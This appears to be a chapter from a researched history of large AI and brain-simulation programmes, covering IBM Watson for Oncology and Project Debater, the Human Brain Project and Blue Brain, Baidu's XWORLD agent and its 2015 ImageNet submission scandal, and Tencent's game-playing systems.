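When STAT published its report in 2017, IBM had not completed any studies of whether patients did better, which would have been more useful than the agreement studies. Customers or IBM staff had taken part in all but one of the agreement studies. Andrew Norden, who was a deputy health chief at IBM until that August, told STAT that the product did not need a clinical trial before going on sale. He compared it to parachutes, whose value is obvious without a trial. The comparison is poor because it was not obvious that the product's advice improved on what doctors already did.

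### The 2018 documents and IBM's defence

Norden had heard much less favourable views inside the company. In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that, according to Advisory Board (2018), he had presented the previous summer. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, quotes the slides as citing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", but adds that no patients were harmed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents attributed the problem to training on a few invented cases and the opinions of a few specialists. IBM replied that its recommendations were based on data from real patients and that it had released 11 software updates in the past year.

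In August, according to WRAL TechWire, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen partners and customers had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson. John Kelly, the IBM executive in charge of research, published a reply, which Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) reproduces in part. He wrote that 230 hospitals and health organisations were using IBM's three cancer products, which had reached 84,000 patients, and that the answer to whether Watson helped doctors make better decisions was "a resounding 'yes'".

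Kelly's figures show that people were using the products, but not that patients benefited. His most specific example was a University of North Carolina study of a different product, Watson for Genomics, which found new mutations relevant to treatment in 32% of patients. That is more impressive than agreeing with doctors. The best case for Watson for Oncology came from a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its advice nearly every time. Advice from leading specialists in New York could well have helped those patients, though that is a more modest achievement than revolutionising cancer care.

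In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analysis business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at just over $1 billion. In 2016 IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven alone, one of the companies it bought to build the business.

### Why the quiz method did not carry over

A Jeopardy! clue normally has one right answer that somebody has already written down. Watson could find it by comparing many texts, and IBM could use thousands of old clues to train Watson on which kinds of evidence to trust. Cancer care often has no agreed answer, so IBM had to rely on the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. A STAT reporter watched three of them try to decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. They had so little evidence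 that they struggled to choose between green (recommended) and orange (for consideration).

The quiz also gave Watson short, self-contained clues, whereas a patient's record may run to many pages, with important facts missing or in conflict. Medical knowledge also changes. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said that the guidelines for advanced lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a single conference presentation. A method that looks for support across many documents works well for established facts, but one new trial can be a good reason to reject what most older articles recommend.

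Watson benefited in the quiz from being able to leave the hardest clues to its rivals, but a medical adviser is most valuable when doctors are unsure. At a Florida hospital, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen. One of them found the accompanying articles reassuring but said he had learned nothing new from Watson.

### Project Debater

IBM's next public challenge was Project Debater, which began in 2012 at the company's laboratory in Haifa, Israel. The goal was a system that could debate an expert on a subject it had not prepared for in advance, a task with no single right answer. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, describes the finished version.

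Project Debater's first component searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, and classified each by the side it supported. The second stored arguments, written or edited by people, that apply to many subjects, such as the risk that banning a product will create a black market. The third predicted what the opponent might argue, transcribed the opponent's speech, looked for the predicted claims in it and selected replies. The last removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and arranged them into a speech.

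On 11 February 2019, before an audience of about 800 in San Francisco, Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Its opponent, Harish Natarajan, had won the European universities' debating championship. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute summary. Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported subsidies and 13% opposed them. Afterwards, 62% supported them and 30% opposed them, so Natarajan won.

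Slonim and colleagues point out that the first vote put their system at a disadvantage, since it could win over at most 21% of the audience and Natarajan could win over up to 87%. This limited how much support Project Debater could gain, but its side also lost 17 percentage points. A vote on a single topic is still a poor measure of debating skill, because people's existing opinions affect how they vote.

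The researchers tested Project Debater on 78 topics. Paid online reviewers read opening speeches without knowing who or what had produced them, and rated Project Debater's above those of every other automatic system tested, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, but below those of human experts. In another test, reviewers read two of its speeches and one by a human opponent. Asked whether Project Debater had given a "decent performance", they gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 topics. This is reasonable evidence that it could handle a wide range of subjects, but the reviewers only read transcripts, and the second test did not compare it with an expert in a full debate.

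Slonim and colleagues openly reported Project Debater's mistakes. In a debate about artificial insemination, it used arguments about farm animals. When it opposed subsidies for athletes, it talked repeatedly about their health problems and only partly addressed the subsidies. They also reported that less than 18% of its words were stock phrases and another 27% came from the collection of general arguments, so people had written or edited about 45% of its words in advance.

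The paper contrasts debate with games such as Jeopardy!, chess and Go, which it places in AI's "comfort zone". Games have clear winners, and researchers can often train systems on large numbers of past games. A program can also win a game with moves nobody understands, whereas a debater has to persuade people who follow the argument. Slonim and colleagues concluded that "humans still prevail" in debate, a much more cautious claim than those IBM had made about Watson and cancer.

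Slonim and colleagues called debating a "composite" task because it requires many skills at once. This description is close to IBM's idea of broad AI, although Project Debater applied its skills to only one activity. The researchers also presumed that a single network trained for the whole task would not easily perform it. Less than two years later, ChatGPT could write speeches and rebuttals on almost any topic without a separate component for each step.

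## The Human Brain Project: simulating a brain

In 2005 IBM also joined the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) in a very different approach to intelligence. Their Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a small piece of rat brain, cell by cell, on an IBM supercomputer. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, later won European Union backing for a much larger plan, the Human Brain Project, which ran from October 2013 to September 2023.

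Most people in the Human Brain Project worked on neuroscience, medicine or computing, and few would have said they were building AGI. But the human brain is the one known example of human-level general intelligence, so a faithful enough copy should be intelligent too, even if its builders don't understand why. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat such copies, known as brain emulations, as a type of AGI, and in 2020 they listed the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain among the four largest AGI projects. The Human Brain Project eventually involved 155 institutions in 19 countries, making it the decade's largest multinational effort with any tie to general intelligence. DeepMind also took ideas from neuroscience, but it never tried to simulate brain cells.

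### What Markram promised and what the documents promised

In 2009 Markram said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years" (quoted in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*). That November an IBM team announced that it had simulated a cat's brain, and Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to the company. IBM's simulated neurons were far simpler than Blue Brain's, and the number of neurons in a simulation means little unless one also knows how detailed each one is.

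The Human Brain Project's proposal of October 2010 aimed to "completely solve" the technological problems of simulating a human brain down to the molecular level, and it promised new treatments for brain disease and "genuine intelligence for robots". A chart in Markram (2012), an article for a general audience, gave dates of 2014 for simulating a complete rodent brain and 2023 for a complete human brain. By then Markram had dropped the goal of molecular detail, writing that a molecular simulation of the human brain would be out of reach even for the next generation of supercomputers.

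The European Commission agreed to fund a more carefully worded goal. The full proposal, quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), aimed to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The description of the first grant in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, uses almost the same phrase. The word "ultimately" set no deadline. Yet when the project won its funding, EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* (2013) announced a plan to "reconstruct the brain, piece by piece" in supercomputer models. The formal goal gave reason to expect databases, software and computers by 2023, but people who had followed Markram could reasonably expect a digital human brain.

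### How to build brain tissue from the bottom up

Critics told Markram that he could never reproduce the brain's wiring because nobody can measure its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. He agreed that nobody could measure them all, but proposed to work out the rules that the wiring follows and use a computer to apply them.

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, digitally reconstructed a piece of cortex from two-week-old rats, taken from the region that processes touch on the hind limb. They kept slices of it alive and pressed very fine glass pipettes against single neurons to record their voltage, filling the cells with a stain to reveal their shape. Of the more than 14,000 neurons they recorded, 2,052 had stained well enough to classify, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions.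 Sorting the neurons by shape gave 55 types, and sorting them by electrical behaviour as well gave 207. Software then made slightly varied copies of the traced cells and packed about 31,000 of them into a virtual block, with the right mix of types for each layer of the cortex.

To wire the block, the software found places where one neuron's axon, its output fibre, passed close to another neuron. This gave more contacts than real tissue has synapses, so the software removed contacts until the block matched measurements from experiments, such as how many synapses a connected pair of neurons usually shares. About 37 million synapses remained, in 8 million connections. The neurons formed 1,941 kinds of connection, and nobody had measured how strong the synapses were in the vast majority of them. Markram and colleagues filled these gaps with averages from broader classes of connection.

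The simulation divides each neuron into short sections and calculates the voltage in each. In its standard form, the equation is

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -\sum_k g_k\,(V - E_k) + I$$

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current from neighbouring sections. Each g is the conductance of one kind of channel in the membrane, or how easily current passes through it, and E is the voltage towards which that channel pulls the cell. Suppose a section rests at −70 millivolts with a capacity of 200 picofarads, and a synapse opens a channel of 1 nanosiemens that pulls towards 0. The current is 1 × 70 = 70 picoamperes, so the voltage starts to rise at 70 ÷ 200 = 0.35 millivolts per millisecond. One synapse has little effect, but if enough open together, the voltage passes a threshold, other channels open, and the neuron fires a spike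 that travels to the neurons it connects to. A supercomputer repeats this calculation for every section of every neuron at each tiny time step.

### Comparing the simulation with tissue

The simulated synaptic responses were at first too weak. Markram and colleagues concluded that earlier experimenters had underestimated synaptic strength, roughly threefold for synapses that excite a neuron and twofold for those that inhibit it, and raised the strengths until the responses matched. For ten kinds of connection not used in this correction, the correlation between simulated and real responses was 0.6, which accounts for only 36% of the variation. The paper's abstract describes the simulations as reproducing experiments "without parameter tuning", which is fair for the later experiments on the whole circuit, but the synapses had already needed a large adjustment.

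A better result came from changing the amount of calcium around the cells. Laboratories usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At the laboratory level, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one a second. At the natural level, the bursts disappeared and the firing became irregular. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. Because the simulation came first, this is stronger evidence than a match with already published results.

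Markram and colleagues acknowledged that the block had no blood vessels, no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and no plasticity, the lasting change in synapses through which a brain learns. Because it lacked plasticity, the circuit could not have learned anything, however realistic its activity.

The work belongs mainly to Blue Brain. EPFL and the Swiss government's ETH Domain paid for most of it, and the paper lists the Human Brain Project among its additional sources of support. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had collected much of the data between 1996 and 2002, before either project began.

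| | Simulated rat tissue | Human brain | Human brain is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 31,000 | 89 billion | 2.9 million times |
| Synapses | 37 million | 100 trillion | 2.7 million times |
| Volume | 0.29 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ | 4.1 million times |

The human neuron and synapse counts come from Markram's 2012 article. To reach a human brain by 2023, the team would have had to enlarge the simulation more than sixfold every year for eight years. It was already behind schedule, since the whole rodent brain had been due in 2014. A rat brain has about 200 million neurons, some 900 times as many as the largest block in the paper, which joined seven such circuits and had roughly 217,000 neurons.

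Faster computers alone would not have closed this gap. The team chose this piece of rat cortex partly because it is one of the best studied, and ethical limits rule out most such experiments on people. Markram planned to build a rodent brain first and adapt it, since all mammalian brains follow common rules. That may work, but the 2015 rules came from one brain region in young males of one rat strain, and the paper acknowledges that this limits how widely its conclusions apply.

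### The open letter

By the time the paper came out, Markram had lost control of the larger project. In spring 2014 its leaders had announced plans for a second phase without the cognitive neuroscience programme, which studied how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception. The project lost 18 laboratories as a result.

On 7 July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They wrote that the project was "not on course" and asked for a transparent review of its science and management. Without one, they wanted the money to go to ordinary grants for individual researchers and would refuse to apply for the project's partner funding. Zach Mainen, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no realistic plan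 for understanding brain function, despite how its leaders had promoted it. The 2010 proposal had listed at least six of the signatories as scientists interested in taking part. One of them, Edvard Moser, shared a Nobel Prize that October for work on how the brain represents location.

Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, made the scientific case against the project in more detail. Both had joined it at the start, and Laurent had signed the letter. They argued that neuroscientists lacked a detailed map of the connections between neurons to guide a large simulation, and that nobody had stated a biological hypothesis for it to test. They thought that, with the experiments cut back, the project was becoming "an expensive database-management project". The complaint that it simulated too much is connected to the complaint that it dropped the study of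 behaviour, because researchers can judge a simulated circuit only if they know what the real one does, which cognitive neuroscientists were trying to find out.

In BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, Markram called the criticism "premature" and compared it to the early backlash against the Human Genome Project. The genome project proved its critics wrong, but as Frégnac and Laurent pointed out, it had a well-defined goal. Anyone could check how much of the genome its laboratories had read, while there was no comparable way to measure how much of a brain the Human Brain Project had understood.

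### Mediation and a change of aims

In September 2014 the project's board of directors began a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. According to Scientific American, all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point. Their March 2015 report, as summarised in Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), criticised the concentration of power in a few scientists, notably Markram, and called for breaking the planned simulation into smaller parts. Pipa and colleagues list other recommendations, including setting concrete goals that the project could reach in the time available and describing those goals accurately to the public.

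Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the board had already voted on 26 February to dissolve the three-person committee that ran the project. A governing board of 22 took over. In March the project voted to restore cognitive neuroscience, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project cognitive neurosciences once again at the centre* (2015). In Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, Markram called the recommendations "constructive" and said they would speed progress towards "a CERN for the brain", a reference to the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Christoph Ebell, the new executive director, told Scientific American that Markram soon stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead.

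Opinions differed on how much had changed. Mainen thought the mediation had gone well, but said in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that he could not tell what practical effect it would have. The project's slides for its funders that September, in FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders 17 Septembre 2015* (2015), describe the Commission's review as positive and the reforms as "bearing fruit". Nine years later, Pipa and colleagues judged that the project had responded fully to the recommendations, but that the early quarrels still divided the field.

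The clearest change was that building a shared research infrastructure, which had always been in the formal documents, became the main goal. In describing a later grant, the University of Milan calls the project the only brain initiative in the world that aimed to build one. On its final home page, the Human Brain Project quotes a 2012 goal, to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research, and declares that it "has delivered". It had largely met that goal, but the page quotes nothing about simulating a complete human brain by 2023.

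### The billion euros

The Commission never promised the Human Brain Project the €1 billion that newspapers usually cited. *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2016), a presentation by FLAG-ERA, a network of European research funders, shows the planned billion split equally between a core project and partner projects. Frégnac and Laurent explained that the Commission would provide about €430 million for the core in the second phase. Researchers elsewhere would have to raise the partners' half from national funders and private sources, then get the project's approval to join.

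Pipa and colleagues put the project's funding by 2023 at €607 million and describe all of it as EU money. That is much more than the Commission had planned to spend on the core, so the figure may include contributions from the participating institutions. Either way, the project received well under €1 billion.

### What existed in 2023

The project's most widely useful product may be its atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut donated brains into slices a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, stained the cells and marked where their arrangement changed from one area to the next. Because people's brains differ, the atlas gives the probability that a point lies in a given area. If the point falls inside the area in seven brains out of ten, the map for that area shows 70% at that point. The atlas has more than 200 such maps, and users can add data on nerve fibres, chemical receptors and brain activity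 to them.

Scientists reach the atlas through EBRAINS, an online platform that grew out of the project's six separate platforms. When the project ended, EBRAINS offered more than 1,000 datasets, 250 models and access to supercomputers, and had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions.

The project also supported two neuromorphic computers, machines whose design imitates the brain's. Markram had argued in 2012 that such machines were needed to save energy, since the brain runs on about 20 watts and he expected a supercomputer able to simulate it to need a million times as much. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, has a million simple processors of the kind used in mobile phones, which send each other a small message whenever a simulated neuron fires. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses electronic circuits whose own voltages behave like a neuron's, so it doesn't have to calculate them.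 It runs a thousand times faster than the brain and can simulate a day of activity in 86 seconds, which helps researchers study slow processes such as learning.

Both machines use much simpler neurons than Blue Brain's, and both grew out of earlier research. The project made them available to outside scientists as services and funded work on their successors. *Pioneering digital neuroscience*, the project's closing brochure, reports that Infineon and BMW were trying out SpiNNaker2. Neuromorphic chips may yet make some AI cheaper to run, but they contributed little to the decade's main advances in AI, which came from neural networks trained on graphics processors and similar chips.

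The medical work got furthest with epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where seizures begin, if they can find it. The project's Virtual Epileptic Patient uses a patient's scans to map the connections between brain regions and gives each region equations for its average activity. Researchers fit this model to recordings of the patient's seizures and use it to estimate where the seizures start. A clinical trial of the method, called EPINOV, was still under way and its results were pending when Pipa and colleagues finished their report in July 2024. The model treats each region as one unit and doesn't simulate its neurons, so the project's most advanced medical work did not depend on the bottom-up method that Markram had promoted.

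Pipa and colleagues praise the project for creating a new "digital neuroscience" and connecting fields that seldom worked together. They wrote for the Commission, which had chosen and funded the project, so their concessions are stronger evidence than their praise. They accept that nobody fully understands the human brain, that work linking its smallest parts to behaviour is at an early stage, and that most researchers cannot simulate large models cell by cell.

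In January 2024 the Commission gave EBRAINS another €38 million to develop its services until 2026. That is about €13 million a year, roughly a fifth of the project's annual average. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software.

### A test the project did not run

The project's early plans included tests of behaviour. Under the 2010 proposal, researchers would connect brain models to robots and compare their memory, adaptability and intelligence with those of animals and people. A model that could find its way round obstacles, or remember where a reward was, would already count as a major breakthrough. In 2012 Markram wrote that the "litmus test" would be to give the virtual brain a virtual body in a realistic world, teach it skills and judge whether it was truly intelligent. He added that a simulated newborn, like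 a real one, should grasp the numbers one to three but none higher.

These were good ideas because the behaviour would have to come from the biology, without anyone programming it in. In practice, researchers might start by simulating a mouse brain from anatomical and electrical data alone, connecting it to a simulated body and putting it in a maze with food at one end. Suppose real mice need about 20 attempts to learn the route, and can't learn it when part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, stops working. If the simulated mouse also needed about 20 attempts, and failed when researchers switched off the same part, that would be strong evidence for the method. They should then repeat the test with much cruder neurons. If that mouse did just as well, the computationally demanding detail would be unnecessary for this kind of intelligence. The 2015 circuit could not have been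 tested this way because it had no plasticity.

Some of the project's final demonstrations involved behaviour. One model recognised objects and scenes for a robot called WhiskEye, another learned to handle objects with a simulated hand, and a third used a simplified hippocampus to solve memory tasks in a maze. But researchers had designed or trained these models for particular tasks, so the models were closer to brain-inspired AI than to a simulation of a brain built up from its cells.

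The project measured its progress with 15 indicators, such as how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed data to it, and exceeded its targets on nine. These are sensible measures for a research infrastructure, but a project could meet all of them without simulating a brain.

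## Baidu and Tencent: general AI as a minor aim

Baidu runs China's leading search engine, and Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and a large video-game business. Both companies set up AI laboratories in the 2010s and occasionally spoke of general intelligence, but neither published anything like DeepMind's two-step plan or OpenAI's Charter. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects in 2020, including both companies' laboratories. Five of the 72 were based in China, but the search was only in English, so it may have missed Chinese projects or statements.

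### What the laboratories were for

Baidu founded Baidu Research in 2014 and hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, to lead it. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) describes his plans for a digital assistant, robotics and cars. Ng left in March 2017. In January 2018, Baidu added two laboratories, one for business intelligence and one for robotics and self-driving cars. It described the mission as "future-looking fundamental research", according to Axios' *Baidu expands AI labs, makes key hires* (2018). In a longer statement carried by ETF Trends, Baidu added that its laboratories would help to "accelerate commercialization".

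Baidu Research said in 2018 that it was working on AGI, but by 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues could not find that AGI was a significant theme of its work. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had already played down the prospect of AGI. Chen (2018) reports in *Baidu's Robin Li* that he told an industry forum Baidu was going to "make machines think like humans". In the same speech he defined AGI as machines thinking like humans and said it was quite far away. By that definition AGI was Baidu's goal, though he mentioned it mainly to reassure people who feared that robots would take over.

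Tencent opened its AI Lab in Shenzhen in 2016 with the slogan "Make AI Everywhere". In Chinese, the lab summed up its goals as academic influence and industrial output. Its website listed games, social networking and tools for Tencent's platforms among its research areas, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no stated interest in AGI there. They included the lab because of what Tencent said about one of its game-playing programs.

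### Baidu's agent in a maze

Baidu's clearest work on general intelligence was a program that learned language in a simulated world called XWORLD. Yu, Zhang and Xu called language a crucial part of human-level machine intelligence in *A Deep Compositional Framework for Human-like Language Acquisition in Virtual Environment* (2017). They borrowed from Facebook's roadmap the idea of a teacher who sets tasks and gives rewards, but gave their agent vision as well.

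XWORLD is a small maze on a flat grid, with walls and objects such as fruit. At each step the agent receives a colour image of the whole maze, centred on itself, and moves up, down, left or right. A simulated teacher gives it a command, such as "Please navigate to the apple" or "Can you move to the grid between the apple and the banana?" At first the agent doesn't know what any of the words mean. It earns a reward for reaching the right place in time. It loses points for hitting a wall or stepping on the wrong object, and a few for every step it takes.

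The teacher also asks questions, such as "What is the object in the north?", and supplies the one-word answer during training. Yu and colleagues wanted the agent to follow commands containing words it had learned only from these answers. For example, an agent that had learned to answer "watermelon" should be able to go to a watermelon when told to, even if it had never received a command containing that word.

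They made this possible by using the same numbers for a word in both tasks. The network describes each square i of the maze with a list of features h and each word with a list u of the same length. The word's score for that square is

$$s_i = \sum_d h_{i,d}\,u_d$$

Suppose there are only two features. A watermelon's square has the values 0.9 and 0.8, an apple's has 0.9 and 0.1, and the word "watermelon" has 1 and 1. The watermelon's square scores 1.7 and the apple's 1.0, so the agent heads for the watermelon. To answer a question about a square, the network uses the same comparison to find the word that fits the square best, so learning "watermelon" as an answer also prepares the agent to find one. For a phrase such as "northwest of the apple", the network finds the apple and then shifts its attention one square.

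In the 2017 experiments, Yu and colleagues held back a tenth of the word combinations, or a tenth of the object words, from the training commands. The table gives the percentage of commands the agent carried out. The last column shows results for a simpler network that reads the whole command at once.

| Type of command | Ordinary commands | Unseen word combinations | Words learned only from answers | The same, simpler network |
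|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 94.6% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 4.1% |
| Go to an object of a given colour | 94.3% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 7.0% |
| Go to a place near an object | 93.1% | 92.6% | 87.1% | 25.7% |
| Go between two objects | 73.9% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 59.7% |

The agent did almost as well with unseen combinations as with ordinary commands. The simpler network's 59.7% in the last row is misleading, because a maze usually contained only one pair of objects with a gap between them. The network had learned to look for the gap and could ignore the objects' names.

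*Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2018) reported a harder test. With half of the word combinations held back, the agent carried out 84.3% of the commands that contained them. With half of the object words held back, it carried out 85.2%, compared with 90.5% in ordinary conditions. When it had met nine out of ten object words only as answers, it still succeeded about 60% of the time.

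This was a success at the kind of recombination that the networks failed at in Facebook's SCAN test, where the problem word was "jump". The two tests are not equivalent, though, because Baidu's researchers had designed their network so that a word's meaning would carry over from answers to commands, and a new word always named something the agent could see. The teacher's sentences also came from templates with a vocabulary of about 185 words. Most of the remaining failures in 2017 were unrelated to language. The agent had no memory and could not plan a route, so it sometimes went in circles when its target was behind a long wall.

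### How Baidu announced it

Baidu's announcement, which ETF Trends republished, was accurate about the maze. It included the condition that the agent could follow a new command only "if enough sentences of a similar form were seen before". But it gave no success rates, and one of its examples was wrong. Yu and colleagues had used cutting fruit to illustrate how people apply an old skill to a new object. Baidu wrote that its agent had transferred the task "cut X with a knife" to a dragon fruit, but the agent in the papers could only move in four directions, and XWORLD had no knives.

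The Quartz headline *Baidu’s AI learned English by learning to find apples in a maze* also overstated the result, because the agent's vocabulary was small. Baidu claimed only to be "one step closer" to machines that learn like people. It planned to move the agent to a three-dimensional world and ultimately to have a human teacher train a physical robot.

### The ImageNet affair

Two years before XWORLD, another Baidu team had caused a scandal over a much narrower task. Ren Wu, a scientist at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, led four colleagues in building a supercomputer to train image-recognition networks. The May 2015 version of *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported that the system's five best guesses missed the right ImageNet label for 4.58% of pictures. Google's best figure was 4.82% and Microsoft's was 4.94%. The paper described the result as "exceeding the human recognition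 performance". The usual human figure, 5.1%, came from one trained person who had labelled 1,500 pictures.

ImageNet's organisers kept the correct labels for the test pictures secret. Teams sent their answers to a server, which returned a score, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. On 19 May ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had got round the limit by creating several accounts, and on 2 June it named Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November and 13 May, including more than 40 in five days in March. The organisers ruled that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

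The limit exists because repeated testing makes a score look better than it is. Suppose a team submits 200 versions of a program, each with a true error rate of 5%, to a hidden test of 1,000 pictures. The average version gets 50 wrong, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 6.9$$

If the versions' luck is independent, the best of 200 will typically make around 31 mistakes, about 2.75 standard deviations below the average. The team can then report an error rate of 3.1%, although that version would get about 5% of new pictures wrong.

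Luck matters less on a bigger test, and ImageNet's test had 100,000 pictures. By the same calculation, the best of 200 versions would gain about 0.19 percentage points from luck, close to Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. But a team that obeyed the rules could have made about 48 submissions in the same period and gained about 0.15 points. Different versions of one system also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of luck. The extra submissions therefore probably gained Baidu little through luck. The organisers were also concerned that the team could have used its test scores to decide which methods to develop further, and that benefit is hard to calculate.

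Matthew Zeiler, who ran the AI company Clarifai, called the affair "pretty bad" in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) and said it was exactly why the competition limited access to its test. Wu's team at first apologised for a "mistake". Baidu (2015) then announced, in a letter from Ng to staff, that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit and that the company had dismissed him. Ng wrote that some of the engineers had heard rumours that other organisations were using several accounts. The engineers specialised in computer systems and did not understand the danger of overfitting, which means tuning a system so closely to particular data that it does worse on new data. Ng set up a panel of senior scientists whom engineers could consult in confidence, and put the rest of the team under Wei Xu, who later worked on XWORLD.

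Wu told AIwire (2015) that his team "didn't break any rules" and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. Ng conceded some ambiguity in how the rules applied. The server's instructions read "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and if "you" meant each person, five people could have made about 240 submissions in the period. Even then, 40 submissions in five days would have exceeded the limit, and five people would not have needed 30 accounts. In July the team withdrew *Deep Image*, citing a mistake in its submissions to the server.

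### Tencent's game systems

Tencent AI Lab worked on the same kinds of games as DeepMind and OpenAI. Its Go program, Fine Art, won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie, China's top player, after giving him a two-stone head start. China's national team later used it for training.

In 2018, the year before DeepMind presented AlphaStar, Tencent's AI laboratory published two StarCraft II programs called TStarBots. One of them chose its actions by hand-written rules and did no learning. Both programs played the full game, but only on one map and with both sides using the same one of the three factions. They beat the game's built-in opponents at every level, including three levels that cheat by seeing the whole map or gathering resources faster. These opponents were much easier to beat than the professionals AlphaStar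 played.

Tencent tested its AI mainly on its own game Honor of Kings, a five-against-five contest much like Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that beat top professionals in the one-against-one version. The program has to choose a button, a direction and a target many times a second, so the number of possible actions is enormous. Tencent had the network choose each part separately and blocked impossible choices, such as using an ability that was not ready. In August 2019, a program called Juewu beat a team of professionals in the five-against-five game.

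Another version learned by imitating people, as the title of *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) indicates. The strongest system learned by self-play and could use 40 heroes, as reported in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Tencent first trained several "teacher" networks on small groups of heroes, then trained one network to imitate all of them, and finally let that network practise with the full 40. The number of possible line-ups was

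$$\binom{40}{5}\binom{35}{5} = 658{,}008 \times 324{,}632 \approx 214 \text{ billion}$$

compared with 4.9 million for the 17 heroes in OpenAI Five's match against OG. Honor of Kings had about 100 heroes by then, so the game was still restricted. The system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of about 642,000 public matches against strong players. As with OpenAI Five, the public matches are better evidence of reliable play than the exhibition games. One network could also play many different heroes, though only within a single game.

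Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a report that Tencent expected Juewu, its system for playing Honor of Kings, to eventually bring it closer to AGI. The claims in Tencent's own papers on Juewu are about the game. Its researchers planned to cover all the game's heroes, shorten the training and release smaller tasks for other laboratories. Tencent also had a commercial reason for the research, and staff from the studio that makes Honor of Kings helped write the 2019 paper.

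### Baidu's position since

After ChatGPT, Baidu talked about general intelligence more often. Its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, argued in a 2024 speech that large models were bringing AGI closer (summarised in Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*). Li still emphasises products. In an interview with Time (2026), he contrasted China's focus on applications with an American "Manhattan Project" approach to AGI. Wu (2026) reports in *Baidu Create 2026* that in May 2026 Baidu presented software agents for customer service, data analysis and writing code.

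CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute, created in late 2020, as the only Chinese AI laboratory whose sole mission is AGI. The institute belongs to neither Baidu nor Tencent.

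## How the stated goals differed

Of the eight programmes, only DeepMind and OpenAI existed mainly to build general AI. For the others it was one aim among several or a distant prospect, and most of the Human Brain Project's scientists were not thinking about it. The table lists what each organisation said it was building, for whom and how openly, its funding sources, and what it said about danger.

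| | To be built | For whom | Openness | Money | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | A general learner | Science, medicine, Google | Papers and some code | Investors, then Google | Had its own safety team |
| OpenAI | Systems that outperform people at most valuable work | All of humanity | Open at first, less so later | Donors, then investors with capped returns | Made safety part of its mission |
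| Facebook AI Research | Machines with common sense | People in their daily lives | Nearly everything published | Facebook | Called the subject premature in 2015 |
| Google Brain | Flexible models that learn their own features | Users of Google's products | Hundreds of papers | Google | Helped write a paper on accidents |
| Microsoft | One flexible system for many problems | Users of its products | Papers; Malmo released | Microsoft | Little about general AI |
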